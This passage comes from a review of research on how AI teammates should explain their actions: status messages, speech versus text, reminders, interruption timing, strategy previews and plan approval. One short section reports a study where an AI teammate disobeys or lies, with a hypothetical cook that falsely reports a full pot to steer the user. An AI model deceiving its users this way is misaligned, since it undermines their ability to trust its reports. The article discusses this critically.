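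The robot made its decisions with two small decision trees. One guessed what the human was doing, and the other used that guess to choose the robot's next action. Each tree had four possible outcomes. The researchers compared three displays:

- **No explanation.** The human saw only their own view of the game and a live view from the robot's position, which was also present in the other two conditions.
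- **Status message.** A short phrase gave the output of the robot's decision tree.
- **Decision tree.** The display showed the whole tree and highlighted the branch in use.

To measure understanding, the first experiment had 48 people watch about ten minutes of play with each display, stopping the game every two minutes for a multiple-choice test of situation awareness. The explanations made no difference to answers about the current situation, presumably because the live views already showed the answers. Both kinds of explanation improved answers about how the robot made decisions, but only the decision tree improved predictions of what the robot would do next.

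These results show that information at one level of a display can improve awareness at another. A phrase naming the robot's current action is level 1 information in Chen and colleagues' model, but it improved people's answers to level 2 questions.

In the second experiment, 30 people aged 18 to 23 built a four-level house from 89 objects as quickly as they could. All had at least 20 hours' experience of the game. They first built the house alone and then three times with the robot, once with each display, in random order. Paleja and colleagues told them that they were playing with three different robots, but the robot's program was the same every time. Half the participants saw information only about how the robot chose its actions, while the other half also saw its guess about what they were doing.

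The solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers divided the participants into 17 experts and 13 novices. The novices finished significantly faster with status messages than with no explanation or with the decision tree, and the tree gave them no advantage over no explanation. The experts were significantly slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display included the robot's guess about them than when it didn't.

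The display that best helped spectators predict the robot did not help anyone build a house faster. The spectators had nothing else to do, but the builders had to look away from the house to read the tree. The robot also switched to a new tree for each of the five phases of the job, so the builders could not learn one tree and then ignore the display.

Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts lost more from paying attention to the explanations than they gained in understanding. After a pilot study with 30 people, they had designed the robot to be highly cooperative, so an experienced player may already have expected most of what it did. An example with invented figures shows how the same messages could help some players and slow others. Suppose players look at the display 40 times, each look takes one second for a status message or three for a tree, and each wasted trip they avoid saves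 ten seconds. Status messages would then save time overall only for players who avoid more than four wasted trips, and trees only for those who avoid more than twelve.

| | Wasted trips avoided | Time saved | Time spent reading | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, status message | 10 | 100 s | 40 s | 60 s faster |
| Novice, decision tree | 12 | 120 s | 120 s | No change |
| Expert, status message | 2 | 20 s | 40 s | 20 s slower |
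| Expert, decision tree | 3 | 30 s | 120 s | 90 s slower |

The experiment did not measure where people looked, so this account remains a hypothesis. The groups were small, and the researchers formed them after seeing the solo times. The result for experts might not carry over to a partner that behaves strangely. Experienced Hanabi players had particular trouble with Other-Play, and a short explanation of its hints might have been worth their time.

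Players' opinions did not reflect these problems. Both experts and novices rated the robot with the decision tree as more intelligent than the robot without explanations, felt closer to it and thought it a better teammate. Yet the robot was the same in both cases, and the tree had not helped them finish sooner.

Other studies do not settle how much skill matters. In *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation*, Zhou (2023) had 42 people work with two agents in a simulated search-and-rescue task. One agent gave brief explanations and the other gave more detailed ones. Zhou found no evidence that matching the amount of detail to people's gaming skill would help, but judged skill partly by how often they played games, which may be a poor measure of how well they could anticipate this particular agent. In the Overcooked experiment that compared text with speech, Fernandes and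 Sardinha (2026) found no significant gain in performance, though they saw early signs that expertise might affect how useful the explanations were.

### Telling drivers what the car does or why

Status messages helped the Minecraft novices, but they can be nearly useless when the user can already tell what the partner is doing. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2015) studied this in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Shortly before the car braked, a voice announced the action ("The car is braking"), the reason ("Obstacle ahead") or both.

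Drivers who heard only the action drove poorly. Drivers preferred to hear only the reason, and drove better with it, but they drove most safely when they heard both. Hearing both also produced more negative feelings.

The difference from Minecraft probably comes from what the user could already perceive. A driver feels the car brake, so announcing it adds little, but from "Obstacle ahead" the driver learns where to look and what to prepare for. The Minecraft robot was often working elsewhere, and although players could follow it on the second view, a phrase saved them the effort of interpreting what they saw.

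Other comparisons fit this explanation. In one set of experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues review, licensed operators running a simulated nuclear plant reported better awareness of the situation when spoken feedback covered both what equipment had failed and why, but not when it covered only what had failed. In another experiment, a robot on a track announced what it saw and did, such as an obstacle on the right and a turn to the left. Adding that it was turning to avoid a collision made no difference to people's awareness. Anyone could have guessed that purpose, so stating it added no information.

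The nuclear experiments also show that it matters where information appears. Operators responded faster and had a lower workload when their screens showed information about individual components beside those components. When a single agent ran the whole plant and separate screens displayed its activities, operators became worse at detecting deviations in the process. As in Minecraft, the explanation may have competed for attention with the process it was supposed to explain.

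### Showing the user what the partner believes about them

A partner's mistakes often start with a wrong guess about what the user wants. Showing that guess should let the user correct it early. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025), participants controlled a worker walking to one of several numbered stations. An automated "fetcher" had to infer the station from the worker's movements and bring the right tool there. The team was scored on how few steps this took.

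The fetcher used a simplified form of Bayesian inference. Whenever the worker stepped away from a station, the fetcher multiplied that station's probability by 0.05 and then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to one. If two stations were equally likely, a step away from one would raise the other to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.025), or just over 95 per cent, which was enough for the fetcher to commit itself.

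One group of participants always saw which stations the fetcher still considered possible, another could see them by pressing a button, and a third never saw them. After exclusions, 279 people remained, each of whom had played four scenarios three times. The groups barely differed in steps taken (p = 0.965) or time (p = 0.928). Their workload and satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly either.

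The claim that sharing beliefs improved how people perceived the collaboration is based on their written answers. ChatGPT identified the themes in these answers, and one of the researchers checked them. Thirty-six per cent of the people without the display described being confused by the fetcher, while 49 per cent of those who always saw the display described trying to influence the fetcher. These comments suggest that the display gave people a better idea of how the fetcher worked. A difference in ratings would have been stronger evidence that they felt better about working with it.

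Amitai and colleagues suspect that reading the display may have briefly overloaded people, which the workload questionnaire could have missed. The display may also have had little to add, since the fetcher could become certain after a single step, and people could then see which way it went. People also had three attempts at each scenario to learn which routes worked. A display of beliefs might be more useful with a partner that stays uncertain for longer, or that acts on a wrong guess before its movements reveal it.

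### Explaining disobedience and lies

Sometimes the user mainly wants to know why an AI teammate did something it should not have done, rather than what it will do next. *I know this looks bad, but I can explain* (Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 156 people on how such explanations affect trust. Explaining the reason increased trust in a teammate that had disobeyed a human's order but reduced trust in one that had lied.

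A likely reason is that the two explanations reveal different things about the partner. Suppose the cook ignores a request for another onion, then explains that the pot was already full. The user learns that the order was mistaken and that the cook was still pursuing the team's goal. Now suppose the cook falsely reports that the pot is full, then explains that it wanted the user to wash dishes. Without the explanation, the user might have blamed a faulty sensor. The explanation shows that the false report was deliberate and gives the user grounds to doubt every later message, including status messages.

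Users may be right to place less trust in a partner that lies. A designer who left out the explanation to protect the partner's ratings would withhold the information users most need to judge the partner.

### Fitting the content to the moment

People who are busy can use less of an explanation. Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which detailed displays did not make up for the harm from high time pressure or a second task. Researchers disagree about how to respond. The National Academies committee reports that some think live information will become more important when AI partners keep learning, because users' mental models will go out of date. Others expect people in demanding military settings to have no attention to spare, and would move explanations to briefings and debriefings.

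Letting users choose how much detail they see does not solve the problem. Tatasciore and colleagues let people choose between a sparse and a detailed display for each mission, but their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. They chose the detailed one 41 per cent of the time, and more often when a mission seemed difficult. Raising the penalty for a wrong decision did not make them choose it more often.

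In the kitchen, a newcomer with both hands full might benefit from the message "Fetching a dish", while an experienced player who can already see the AI cook turning might do better with no message. If the cook is about to do something neither player would expect, a brief reason would be worth the interruption, provided there is still time to change course. An explanation of the cook's decision rule can wait until nobody is busy cooking.

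## Timing, speech and reminders

An automated cook can announce "Fetching a dish" as text at the edge of the screen or as speech, and it can do so before it turns towards the dishes, as it turns, or when it already has a dish in hand. A player who is watching the pots may miss the text, and a player who hears the message too late will already have picked up a second dish.

### The same words as text and as speech

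In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha compared written and spoken messages from an automated cook in Counter Circuit, the Overcooked kitchen with a long counter in the middle. In the cook's learned policy, a "manager" layer chose one of 12 subtasks, such as serving a soup, and a "worker" layer turned that choice into movements. The messages came directly from the manager's choices, so no second program had to infer what the cook was doing.

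However, the manager made a new choice at every time step. When eight graduate students tried a version that displayed every choice, they could not follow the stream of messages, and many of the changes did not affect what they should do. The researchers therefore let the cook speak in only four situations.

| Trigger | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The human is in or near the cook's path | "Excuse me, I want to serve the soup" |
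| Critical path | The cook starts a subtask the team cannot do without, such as adding the last onion | "I'll place the onion in the pot" |
| Distance | The cook has walked a set number of tiles since its last message | "I'm going to pick up a dish" |
| Subtask change | The manager switches to a new subtask | "Now I'll pick up an onion" |

After each message, the cook stayed quiet for at least six seconds, which allowed about 14 messages in an 80-second session. The game ran at ten frames a second, so the manager could make about 60 choices between messages.

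Each of the 38 players took part in four sessions. One group got no messages, another saw them for four seconds in a bar at the bottom of the screen, and a third heard a synthetic voice read them out. In the table, the estimates for the first and last sessions assume that each group improved at a constant rate.

| | No messages | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
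| Improvement per session | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Estimated score, first session | 118 | 101 | 99 |
| Estimated score, last session | 132 | 125 | 133 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

Taken together, the players with messages averaged 114 points, 11 fewer than the players without them. The difference, about half the usual 20 points for a soup, was not significant (p = 0.136). The differences in improvement were not significant either (p = 0.151).

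Fernandes and Sardinha take the faster improvement as a hint that explanations help people adapt to the agent. The estimates also fit a less favourable reading, because players with messages seem to have started about 18 points behind, and by the last session the speech group had caught up but not moved ahead. The messages may have distracted players at first, or the groups may have differed by chance from the start. With so few players, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects.

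Several players in the text group did not notice the messages until the later sessions. One had been watching the middle of the screen and noticed them only in the last session, which was also that player's best. Everyone in the speech group heard the messages, so the experiment partly compared speech with unread text. The two groups' workload ratings did not differ significantly.

### Whether speech made a promise

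Of the 13 ratings of the agent and the teamwork, only the felt bond differed significantly between groups after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Players who heard the messages felt a weaker bond than the text and silent groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

Fernandes and Sardinha think spoken announcements led players to expect a commitment that the policy could not keep. When a human teammate calls out "I'll get the soup", others assume it will be done and plan around it. But the manager could drop a subtask a tenth of a second after the cook announced it. Players could overlook a broken announcement when it appeared on the screen, but not when it was spoken aloud.

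Some of the players' comments support this. One player in the text group noticed that the agent repeatedly announced one action and then did another, so the problem was not limited to speech. A player in the speech group had expected to become more synchronised with the agent over time, but felt that it got in the way more with each session.

Other explanations fit the ratings about as well. The voice came from each player's own browser, so its quality varied, and an unnatural voice might weaken the bond by itself. The players also heard announcements as often as every six seconds from a partner they could not answer, and one complained that they had no way to tell it to act differently. The text group missed many of its messages, so speech may have made a difference only because it ensured that people received them. Only ten people heard the voice, so any explanation is tentative.

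An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same voice to two agents, one that finishes every subtask it announces and one that is free to switch. If players feel less close to an agent because it abandons subtasks it announced, they should feel closer to the one that always finishes. If the voice or the constant talking is the cause, they should give both agents low ratings.

### Before or after the action

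A partner that plans ahead can explain an action before taking it. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this matters. Thirty-two people each took four rides in a simulated self-driving car that did something unexpected but reasonable three times per ride. In one ride, the car gave its reason seven seconds before acting, as in "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead." In another, it gave its reason within a second after acting. In a third, it said nothing, and in the fourth, it gave its reason and asked permission.

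People rated their trust in the car higher when it explained beforehand than in any of the other rides. Explaining alone was not enough to raise trust, since the average rating for the two rides with explanations before or after the action was no higher than for the silent ride. Anxiety and workload did not differ significantly between rides. When people ranked the four rides by trust at the end, they placed the car that asked permission about level with the one that explained beforehand, but they had rated the car that asked as less intelligent.

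The rides differed in their incidents as well as in when the car explained its actions. The car that gave explanations afterwards had to avoid a truck that stopped abruptly, while the one that gave them beforehand had to slow down for an oversized vehicle. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from how alarming the incidents were. The passengers also had no driving to do, so the experiment could not show whether an early explanation helps people coordinate with a partner.

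A late explanation may still help people understand a system. Du and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Körber and colleagues in which a car asked the driver to take over and explained why afterwards. Trust did not rise significantly, but drivers felt that they understood the system and its reasons better. They could use that understanding the next time the car asked them to take over.

A partner can explain an action in advance only if it has already chosen it. The simulated car announced its action and then carried it out. The manager in Counter Circuit could make about 70 choices in seven seconds, so it could not give such notice. A designer could have the cook announce a choice only after the manager had kept making it for a full second. This would filter out the briefest changes, but it would delay the message by a second, and the cook could still change course afterwards.

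### How often to speak

The most helpful number of messages depends on how hard the task is. In *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on Human-AI Collaboration Performance*, Liu, Shrutika and colleagues had 16 people play Overcooked-AI with four versions of a partner built on a language model. One never spoke, one spoke only when asked, one suggested a strategy about every 20 seconds, and one gave an instruction for every subtask.

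In the easiest kitchen, teams did best with the partner that waited to be asked, averaging 83.6 points. In the medium kitchen, teams did best with the partner that gave constant instructions, scoring nearly twice as much as with the one that waited. In the hardest kitchen, occasional suggestions worked better than constant instructions. Some players there said the partner was less intelligent than they were, and Liu and colleagues suggest that players had to spend time assessing and correcting its advice.

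The players often preferred a partner they scored lower with. In the easiest kitchen, nine of the 16 chose the silent partner, with which they had the lowest scores. In the medium kitchen, nobody chose the partner that gave constant instructions, although they scored highest with it. A designer who sets the number of messages by satisfaction alone may leave people without help they could use. The four partners differed in what they said and whether they took orders, so the results do not isolate the effect of message frequency.

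People may need fewer messages as they get used to a partner. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2023) found, according to Fernandes and Sardinha, that people preferred an AI teammate that volunteered information, but that too many messages distracted them, particularly once the team had settled into a routine. In that study, a hidden human played the AI. The finding suggests that a cook should announce its trips to the dishes for the first few soups, and after that only when it is about to do something different.

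Messages can also arrive in batches. In *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?*, Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025) had 120 people search a simulated disaster area for ten minutes with a robot that estimated how competent and willing they were. The robot used these estimates to decide what to do. For example, if a player claimed to have searched a room whose entrance was still blocked, the robot might go back and check other rooms the player had reported as searched.

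In every condition, the robot sent basic messages about its actions. One group got nothing more. The others also learned how far the robot trusted them, in one of five styles:

- short text explanations whenever its trust changed;
- a live bar chart with no explanations;
- live charts with explanations that appeared when the player pointed at them;
- text summaries, two of them during the mission and one at the end;
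- graphical summaries with explanations that appeared when the player pointed at them.

Players rated their trust in the robot on a five-point scale at 3.66 with the basic messages and between 4.09 and 4.24 with the four styles that included explanations. Satisfaction rose from 3.79 to between 4.28 and 4.51. The bare chart did not raise either rating significantly. None of the five styles differed significantly from another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer live messages to summaries, or text to pictures. It was not designed to test those differences, because a different student designed each style and the styles varied in several ways at once.

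The ratings may have been higher partly because the robot's trust in the players was high throughout, so most of them were reading that it trusted them. Players who saw the bare chart scored 0.80 on the robot's measure of their competence, compared with 0.66 for players who got only the basic messages. They may have treated the chart as a guide to what the robot wanted, even though they did not like the robot any better for it.

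### Reminders

A reminder is an unrequested message that brings a goal, a commitment or a neglected task back to the user's attention. Suppose the user has promised to put the last onion in the second pot but has gone off to serve a soup. The AI cook could say, "The second pot still needs an onion." The message is about the user's job, but it also reveals that the cook's strategy is to leave that pot to the user. If the cook then fills the pot itself, the reminder will have misled the user about who does what.

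Few experiments have tested reminders from an AI teammate. Most of what researchers know comes from work on prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later. In *Prospective Memory Performance in Simulated Air Traffic Control*, Wilson, Strickland and colleagues (2019) had people manage simulated air traffic and sometimes told them to delay handing over an aircraft and then depart from the usual procedure. People forgot more often as the wait increased from 37 to 117 seconds. Interruptions during the wait did not make them forget more often, although earlier laboratory work had suggested they might.

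A reminder that stays on the screen may not prevent such lapses, because people stop noticing it. In simulated air traffic control, a reminder that flashed when the person needed to act worked better. But the psychologist Shayne Loft, one of Wilson's co-authors, warns in the Association for Psychological Science's *Memory Research Offers Clues to Preventing Human Error* that reminders can distract people if they come too often or at the wrong time.

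A calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose the team loses 15 steps if the user has forgotten the onion, and listening to a reminder takes 3 steps. The reminder is worth giving only if the chance that the user has forgotten is above 3/15, or 20 per cent. Just after the promise, that chance might be 5 per cent, and a reminder would save less than one step on average. A minute later it might be 40 per cent, and a reminder would save six. Once the user is walking towards the pot with an onion, the chance is close to zero, so a reminder would be nagging.

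To apply this rule, the cook has to track what the user means to do and whether it still needs doing. *ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for a reminder: the person has formed an intention, has not yet carried it out and can act on it now. For example, someone who has run out of oat milk could use a reminder when passing a grocery shop, but not while at work or after buying some.

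The researchers built 1,000 simulated cases, four versions of each of 250 everyday scenarios. In one version a reminder is due. In the other three, the person cannot act yet, has already dealt with the matter or never had the intention. They used 600 cases for training and the other 400 to test their system and other language models. Their system gave 67 per cent of the reminders that were due and spoke in 4 per cent of the cases that called for silence. GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model that could read the person's whole history, gave 77 per cent of the reminders but also spoke in 24 per cent of the cases where it should have been silent.

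Most false reminders seem to come from a system failing to detect that a job is done. When the researchers removed the component that links an event to later developments, their system gave just as many correct reminders, but its rate of false ones rose from 4.3 to 14.7 per cent.

Even the lower rate could annoy people in everyday use, where reminders are due much less often than in one case out of four. If a reminder were due at two moments out of 200, the system would give one or two useful reminders and eight or nine needless ones at these error rates. Ordinary moments may be easier to judge than the benchmark's cases, many of which closely resemble a case where a reminder is due. No people used the system, so the results measure how well it timed its reminders, not whether they helped.

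### Choosing the moment to interrupt

*When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) traces the trade-off between the value of help and the disruption of interrupting to work by Horvitz in 1999. It studies this trade-off in group chats by keeping an AI's contribution the same, varying only when it arrives, and having participants judge the timing. Many earlier benchmarks assumed that each conversation had a single correct moment to speak, and often used artificial conversations.

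A natural break in the work is usually a good time for an AI to offer help. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes a study of 24 software developers in which unrequested help made them 17 per cent more efficient when it came at a pause, such as after finishing a function. It also reports that developers found code suggestions of the same quality supportive at a pause but disruptive while they were writing. When suggestions came too often, some developers began waiting for the AI instead of trying problems themselves.

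*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) summarises research on phone notifications, in which people's willingness to receive a message depended on its content, who sent it and how they had responded to earlier ones, as well as on whether it came during a pause. *Jarvis* (2026) points out that a spoken message in a group takes up time that everyone shares and displaces whoever might have spoken next, whereas people can leave a notification for later.

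The right timing also depends on the person's skill. *Pro²Assist* (2026) tested a system that watches people through a wearable camera and guides them through a task step by step. One of the 20 participants, who had done the task before, saw no use in waiting for an instruction on a short, simple step. Another reached for the cinnamon and got help with the banana slices beside it, but the system corrected itself as soon as the participant picked up the cinnamon. An occasional wrong guess is acceptable when the system corrects it this quickly.

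*ProACT* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for AI in group conversations. The AI should speak only when there is evidence that the collaboration is breaking down, and should stay silent while the group is making progress or sorting out the problem itself. Under this rule, an automated cook would say nothing when two players reach for the same dish and one of them steps back. However, waiting for clear evidence may lose the team time that an earlier message could have saved.

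### Stepping in when plans diverge

*Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces an AI coach that tries to step in earlier. The coach watches a team without taking part in the task, infers what each member is trying to do, and speaks when their intentions have diverged in a way likely to harm the team's performance.

In one of the two test tasks, a person and a robot had to work together to load each of three heavy boxes onto a truck, but they could see only part of the room and could not talk. If one walked to the first box and the other to the third, both would stand waiting. In the other task, a fire engine and a police car had to rescue seven flood victims, sometimes together and sometimes separately.

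To learn how people behave in these tasks, the researchers first had 40 others play them and mark where they intended to go. From these games the coach learned the likelihoods it needs to infer intentions with Bayes' rule. It speaks if

g(x* | s) − g(x̂ | s) > c + δ

Here g is the score the team can expect from situation s, x̂ is the set of intentions the coach has inferred, x* is the best shared plan, c is the penalty for interrupting, and δ is a safety margin. For the boxes, the researchers set c to one time step and δ to five, so the coach speaks only if the expected gain is above six. If it predicts that a team will score 84 as things stand and 92 if both go to the first box, the gain is eight and it speaks. If the robot is likely to change direction by itself and the gain is only four, the coach says nothing.

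Each time the coach stepped in, the game stopped until the player confirmed having seen the suggestion. Thirty people played with the coach and 30 without. With the boxes, coached teams scored 90.8 on average, even after the researchers deducted a step for every interruption, while uncoached teams scored 78.6. In the flood, coached teams rescued 6.1 victims and uncoached teams rescued 5.3. Both differences were significant. The coach stepped in an average of 3.9 times with the boxes and 2.3 times in the flood.

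The gains show that a few well-chosen messages can help a team, but good timing may not be the main reason. The coach could see the whole scene, and its suggestions gave players information they could not get otherwise. A comparison group that received the same kind of suggestion at fixed intervals would have shown how much the timing contributed. Stopping the game also guaranteed that players read the message, and a partner in a moving car or a busy kitchen cannot guarantee that. The deduction of one step was the researchers' own estimate of how much an interruption sets a team back.

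In the flood task, too, players liked the coach's timing least. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones on every question about the coach except whether its suggestions were timely. One participant said a late suggestion had wasted a few moves.

The coach told players where to go, without explaining what the robot was doing or why. Players with and without the coach gave similar ratings for how fluently the team worked, how much the robot contributed to that fluency and whether the team improved over time. A player could follow every suggestion and still be unable to predict the robot without the coach, but Seo and colleagues did not test whether players could do this.

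## Showing the strategy before acting

A strategy preview, unlike the coach in the box-loading game, shows users in advance what their partner will do, so they can plan around it. In the kitchen, a preview could be three arrows showing the automated cook's next moves, a line along its route to the serving point, the sentence "You bring the onions and I'll deliver", or a numbered list of steps for the next soup.

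A car's navigation system can display its route because it works out the whole route before the trip starts. Many learned policies choose one action at a time and have no plan to display, so a designer has to construct the preview separately. One way is to run the policy forward in a copy of the game and draw the moves or route it takes. But in Overcooked-AI, the AI cook's second move depends on what the human does first. The human has six possible actions at each step, which makes 216 possible sequences over three steps and more than 60 million over ten. The designer has to guess which sequence the human will choose, and the guess gets less reliable the further ahead the preview goes.

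A division of labour can stay the same across many different sequences of moves, so a designer can look for it in recordings of whole games. Agents built on language models, by contrast, often write a plan before they act, and the text then guides their actions.

### Announcing one of several good strategies

Suppose two cooks can divide the work in either of two ways, and the team's score for a session depends only on whether their choices fit together:

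| | Cook delivers | Cook fetches onions |
|---|---|---|
| **Human fetches onions** | 100 | 40 |
| **Human delivers** | 40 | 100 |

Both of the combinations that score 100 are Nash equilibria, which means that no player can do better by switching alone. In symbols, for every player i,

R_i(z₁\*, …, z_i\*, …, z_N\*) ≥ R_i(z₁\*, …, z_i, …, z_N\*)

Here R_i is player i's reward, the starred strategies are the ones in the combination, and z_i is any other strategy player i might try.

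If both cooks choose at random, they match half the time and average 70 points. A user who has seen the AI cook deliver in seven sessions out of ten will fetch onions and average 82. The user can't gain the other 18 points by thinking harder, because nothing in the game favours either arrangement. If the AI cook truthfully announces its plan and the user acts on it, they score 100.

In *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had robots make such announcements in two computer games. In a maze, a human and a robot each had to fetch a jewel from behind a door that opened only while the other stood on a button. They could collect the jewels in different orders and from different sides. In a navigation game, a human and two robots crossed an open space to separate goals without colliding.

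The researchers reduced each strategy to a few pictures in four steps:

1. They collected many complete games. For the maze, they used recordings of pairs of people. For the navigation game, a program that computes equilibria solved the game from 500 slightly different starting positions.
2. A clustering algorithm grouped games that followed similar strategies. It found three groups in the navigation game.
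3. Within each group, they looked for landmark states, which are situations that every game in the group passes through. One landmark in the maze might show the human on the upper button and the robot holding the upper jewel.
4. For the maze, ChatGPT described in fewer than 15 words what happens between one landmark and the next.

To decide where an explanation should begin, they looked for the last situation the strategies have in common. They found it by comparing the policy's action probabilities under each pair of strategies using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Ahmad and colleagues also used to keep their cook's patterns distinct. A large divergence shows where the choice of strategy starts to affect the policy's actions.

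Participants saw landmark pictures, a video of one complete game, the same video with pauses at the landmarks, or no explanation. They played one game with a robot that had explained its strategy, then further games in which it explained the other strategies. Finally, they played with a new robot that chose a strategy at random and did not announce it. Of the 49 participants, 43 provided usable data in each game, with 7 to 14 in each group.

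In the maze, people who saw landmarks in either form finished the first game significantly faster than people who saw no explanation, but people who saw the plain video did not. In the navigation game, all three kinds of explanation made the first game faster. A video of one game includes movements unrelated to the strategy, which may matter more in the maze, where each player depends on the other to open a door. Players without explanations tended to repeat the first strategy they used, while those who saw landmarks tried more strategies.

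None of the explanations helped people finish faster with the new robot that announced nothing. Pandya and colleagues suggest that by then everyone had practised enough to adapt. The experiment therefore supports announcing a strategy at the start of a partnership, when the user has no other information about it.

The maze result also depended on how the researchers built the robot. They first tried a learned policy, but under one of the strategies it completed the game with only a quarter of the pilot participants. They replaced it with a simple planner that moves from one landmark to the next. The preview was accurate partly because the robot followed the landmarks shown in the preview.

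### Predicting the moves of an opaque partner

When designers cannot rebuild the partner to match its preview, they can train a second model to predict what it will do. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* did this for two automated cooks whose policies were neural networks. The researchers recorded each cook playing with a copy of itself and with other automated cooks. Some of these partners were versions from early in training, when they earned only 35 or 70 per cent of their best score. The second model learned from these games to predict the cook's next three actions from the last ten time steps, and it did not need access to the cook's neural network. The screen showed the predictions as arrows and icons that changed in size and transparency along the predicted path.

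Eighty-seven people played in five kitchens with both cooks. One group saw no predictions, another saw random ones, and the third saw the model's. In four of the five kitchens, teams that saw the model's predictions scored significantly higher than teams that saw none. Random predictions brought no such gain, so just having arrows on the screen does not explain the benefit.

When the cooks played with people, the model correctly predicted between 60 and 87 per cent of individual actions, depending on the cook and the kitchen. A three-move preview is right only if all three moves are right, which would happen 22 to 65 per cent of the time if errors were independent. Errors probably come in runs, which would raise those figures. The model was usually less accurate with people than with automated partners, because people did things that were not in its training games.

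The game ran at five steps a second, so the arrows showed only the next 0.6 seconds. That is long enough for a player to see which way the cook is going around a counter and stay out of its path, but seldom long enough to show who will deliver the next soup. The researchers credit the predictions with improving the team's strategy as well as its movements, but the one kitchen without a gain suggests that avoiding collisions mattered most. In that kitchen, one player could load the pots while the other served, and their paths hardly crossed.

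Players who saw the model's predictions felt better able to predict the cook's intentions than players in the other two groups. They did not take a prediction quiz, and the arrows were on the screen throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether they had learned how the cook behaves or were only reading the display.

### Approving a written plan

Agents built on language models often show the user a written plan and wait for permission to start. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, which browses the web, writes code and handles files. When a user asks for a spreadsheet of recent papers on a topic, the system proposes that a browsing agent find the papers and a coding agent then put their details into a file. The user can edit these steps directly or type a request for changes before accepting the plan.

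Seeing the plan first lets the user correct a misunderstanding before the agent works for minutes or hours based on it. The user can also add something the agent may not know, such as which shop sells a particular laptop charger. But both benefits depend on the user noticing what is wrong with the plan.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people do this. In the study, 248 people used an agent built on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, for six simulated tasks such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip. About half could edit the agent's plan, and about half could check and correct each action as the agent carried it out. Some people could do both, and some could do neither.

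All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. He and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the participant trusted a plan with top marks for quality or distrusted one with lower marks. Participants mostly trusted the plan they saw, whether or not it was good. For the three tasks where the agent's original plan was good, 75 to 97 per cent of each group answered correctly, but for the three where it was flawed, only 3 to 27 per cent did.

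The currency task is the clearest case. The user wanted to make two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it always left one out. People who could not edit this plan never got a correct result, yet 80 per cent or more of them trusted it. The plan looks fine when read as ordinary English, so to spot the flaw, a user had to remember from the tutorial how the agent turns a step into an action. Users therefore needed a mental model of the agent to judge the plan, although the plan was supposed to help them form one.

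The other figures are harder to interpret, because a plan's quality did not always determine its result. The plan for repaying a credit card had flaws, but the agent completed the task correctly 78 per cent of the time without help. Trusting that plan was reasonable, although the scoring counted it as a mistake. The plan for the trip was faultless, but the agent succeeded only 6 per cent of the time without help because it kept choosing an itinerary that did not match the request. Across all the tasks, about a third of the plans with top marks led to a wrong result.

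Letting people edit the plans raised success in the currency task from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent, but lowered it from around 90 per cent to around 80 in the alarm task, where the plan was already correct. Editing lowered the average quality of all three good plans. Checking the agent's actions was more useful in the trip task, where it raised success to more than 20 per cent.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) draws on this study to recommend that the agent usually write the plan alone and that people supervise its execution. For the riskiest work, it adds expert approval of the plan before anything runs. Expertise matters here because ordinary users would have stopped few of the three flawed plans in He and colleagues' study, which were for the tasks that people considered riskiest.

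*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to make people examine plans more closely. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from an AI, and planted a plausible error, such as a missing step, in three of the plans. Some participants had to say what the AI had assumed when it chose a step. Others had to imagine what would happen if an important step failed or changed, and the rest did both or neither.

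People who considered the AI's assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people who answered the "what if" question, but not significantly less often than people who answered neither question. However, an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks linked the question about assumptions to less accurate feedback than no question. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that such questions help. Participants could also see the finished draft, whereas someone approving a plan in advance has only the plan.

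People can miss errors even in finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Despite feeling confident, they often missed errors that caused no visible failure, but they readily identified faulty code when a check failed. A plan cannot fail a check before it runs, so people reading one get no such warning.

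Running the plan one step at a time gives the user some results to judge. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a document editor in which a researcher and an agent share a plan for a task such as reviewing literature. The researcher can assign each step to either the agent or themselves, run steps one at a time or together, correct a step's output, and change later steps.

Sixteen researchers compared the shared plan with a chat window connected to the same agent. They found the plan easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 3 for the chat window, and about as easy to use. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed, often in response to results. One participant reran a search for papers to cover different venues, then revised the rest of the plan. The study shows that people will change a plan when they can see what it produces. Feng and colleagues did not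 plant any errors, so it doesn't show whether people would catch a bad plan.

### When the partner changes its plan

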